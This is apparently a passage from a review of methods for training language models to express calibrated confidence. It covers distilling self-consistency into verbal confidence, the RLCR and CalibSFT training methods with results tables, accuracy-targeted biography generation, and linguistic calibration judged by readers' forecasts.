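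The trained Llama model could also rate answers from GPT-4o, whose parameters outsiders can't change. Its ratings had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. The Llama model's ratings were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63 compared with 0.59.

### A planned experiment that failed, and its rescue

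Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train a model to state in one answer a confidence that would otherwise take ten answers to estimate. The model was Gemma 3 4B, which stated close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. Cacioli registered the method and the rules for judging it before evaluating the model, which makes it harder to present a failure as a success.

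The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. For each question, Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its own most common answer, followed by the target confidence.

Cacioli calls the count self-consistency, but it measures how often the answers match an answer key, not how often they match each other. If the model gives the same false birthplace ten times, the agreement is 100% but the target confidence is 5%. This training could therefore teach a model to doubt repeated errors, which semantic entropy can't detect.

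The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. That left 1,107 questions, the great majority with a target confidence of 95%. After training on them, the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and its accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Under the registered rules, this result meant stopping. The model had seen so few examples of low confidence that its best strategy was to write 95% every time.

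Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back and trained the model again. AUROC on new questions rose to 0.77. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.50, so the gain came from the targets and not just from practice with the format.

The rescued model's confidence ratings are useful for sorting answers but not as probabilities. It almost always gave a rating of either 5% or 95%, and 77.1% of the answers it rated 95% were right, compared with 22.3% of those it rated 5%. Discarding every answer rated 5% would therefore also discard many correct ones.

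Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points. Imitating false answers can't fully explain the drop, because the first version was trained only on correct answers. A simple predictor based on the original model's internal activity had an AUROC of just over 0.80, so a developer with access to the model could get a better ranking without changing its answers. The rescue was outside the registered plan and used one model and one training run, and Cacioli asks for a replication.

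### Numbers the model hardly ever writes

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because a model learns only from the confidence numbers it happens to write. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined this in three open reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before calibration training, the models gave a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems, and they usually gave one of a few high numbers even when the answer was wrong.

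If πᵢ is the probability that the model writes number i, uᵢ is the average reward for writing it, and J is the average reward over all the numbers it might write, then training changes the model's tendency to write i in proportion to

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and states its confidence as either 95% or 40%. If it states 40% once in five answers, the calibration reward pushes it towards that number with a strength of about 0.048. If it states 40% once in a thousand answers, the strength is 0.0003, about 160 times weaker. Stating 40% is better in both cases, but the model hardly learns this in the second. ConfTuner's penalty also weights each number by its probability, so the same formula applies. This might explain why ConfTuner changed Qwen so little, but that is only a guess.

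When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it still chose from a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues had also found that RLCR improved this model less than the older Qwen2.5. Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.36 after training for correctness.

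Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average target still matches the 40% success rate. They then pick equal numbers of examples for every target. The model learns the confidence from all the answers but the reasoning only from the right ones. This avoids Cacioli's choice between teaching false answers and leaving out low confidence.

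The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests, the subject it trained on, and eight others, most of them factual questions.

| | Mathematics: calibration error | Mathematics: AUROC | Other tests: calibration error | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
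| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but in the final tests it was clearly higher than before training. The narrow range of numbers therefore limits RLCR but does not make it useless. CalibSFT also improved the calibration of four other reinforcement learning methods. On subjects outside the training data, however, the calibration error of 0.18 is still large, and CalibSFT alone made the ranking of answers worse.

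### Biographies written to a requested accuracy

These methods attach a number to one short answer. A biography contains dozens of claims, and a percentage after each would make it tiresome to read. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead let the user request a level of accuracy, such as 90%, and trained a model to leave out its lower-confidence claims.

To make the training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B, a small assistant model, write biographies of 500 people. GPT-4 split each biography into individual facts, and Mistral gave the probability that each fact was true. The researchers removed facts one at a time, starting with the least probable, until the rest reached the requested level of accuracy when checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4 then joined the remaining facts into a fluent text. The researchers repeated this for levels from 10% to 100% and trained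 Mistral on the results.

The test used 183 other people and FActScore. The table shows how many biographies reached each level.

| | 80% of facts supported | 90% supported | 100% supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Level requested, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Level requested, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for greater accuracy didn't help. Training helped, but the trained model still fell short four times out of five when asked for 80% accuracy. It was more likely to write a biography with no errors when asked for 100% than to reach 80% when asked for 80%. A user who wants at least 80% accuracy would therefore do better to ask for 100% and accept fewer details.

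The model often fails to follow the requested level, so that level isn't a reliable measure of how accurate the text is. Mohri and Hashimoto's conformal filter does come with a guarantee, though it needs extra processing for every biography. Gong and colleagues tested only this one small model. Their result also needs independent repetition, because Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of five earlier factuality methods.

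### Judging a hedge by what readers conclude

Writers usually express doubt with words such as "probably" or "may have", so we have to decide what those words mean before we can judge whether a text is calibrated. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) interprets them through readers' forecasts. After reading a passage, a person answers a related question by giving a probability for each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated if the forecasts that readers make from its passages are calibrated.

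A biography might say that a chemist was "probably born in Lyon, though possibly in Geneva". Asked for her birthplace, a reader might then give Lyon 70%, Geneva 20% and everywhere else 10%. The hedges are well calibrated if, over many passages and questions, the answers to which readers give 70% are right 70% of the time. This test doesn't require anyone to assign a percentage to "probably" in advance.

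A vague passage could pass this test, because readers could base their forecasts on how common each birthplace is. But the definition also lets developers train a model by scoring readers' forecasts with a rule such as the Brier score, which rewards useful details as well as calibration. If the person was born in Lyon, a passage that leads readers to give Lyon a 90% probability would score better than one that leaves them at 10%.

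Under this definition, calibration depends on the reader. If one reader takes "probably" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, the same biographies can't be calibrated for both. A model trained with one kind of reader may therefore mislead another.

Li and colleagues trained a Llama model to state its confidence as a percentage, then asked it to express its uncertainty in words instead. It produced phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o estimated the percentage that each phrase implied. The average calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model's phrases and 0.11 for the trained model's percentages. So the training carried over from numbers to words, at least when GPT-4o interpreted them. People might interpret the phrases differently or skip them, which the experiment didn't test.

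It is also hard to tell how widely commercial chatbots have been trained this way. The experiments with RLCR, ConfTuner and CalibSFT all used open models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers of commercial models seldom publish calibration results. If a chatbot tells a user it is 90% sure of the chemist's birthplace, the user therefore usually can't look up how often its answers at that confidence level are right.
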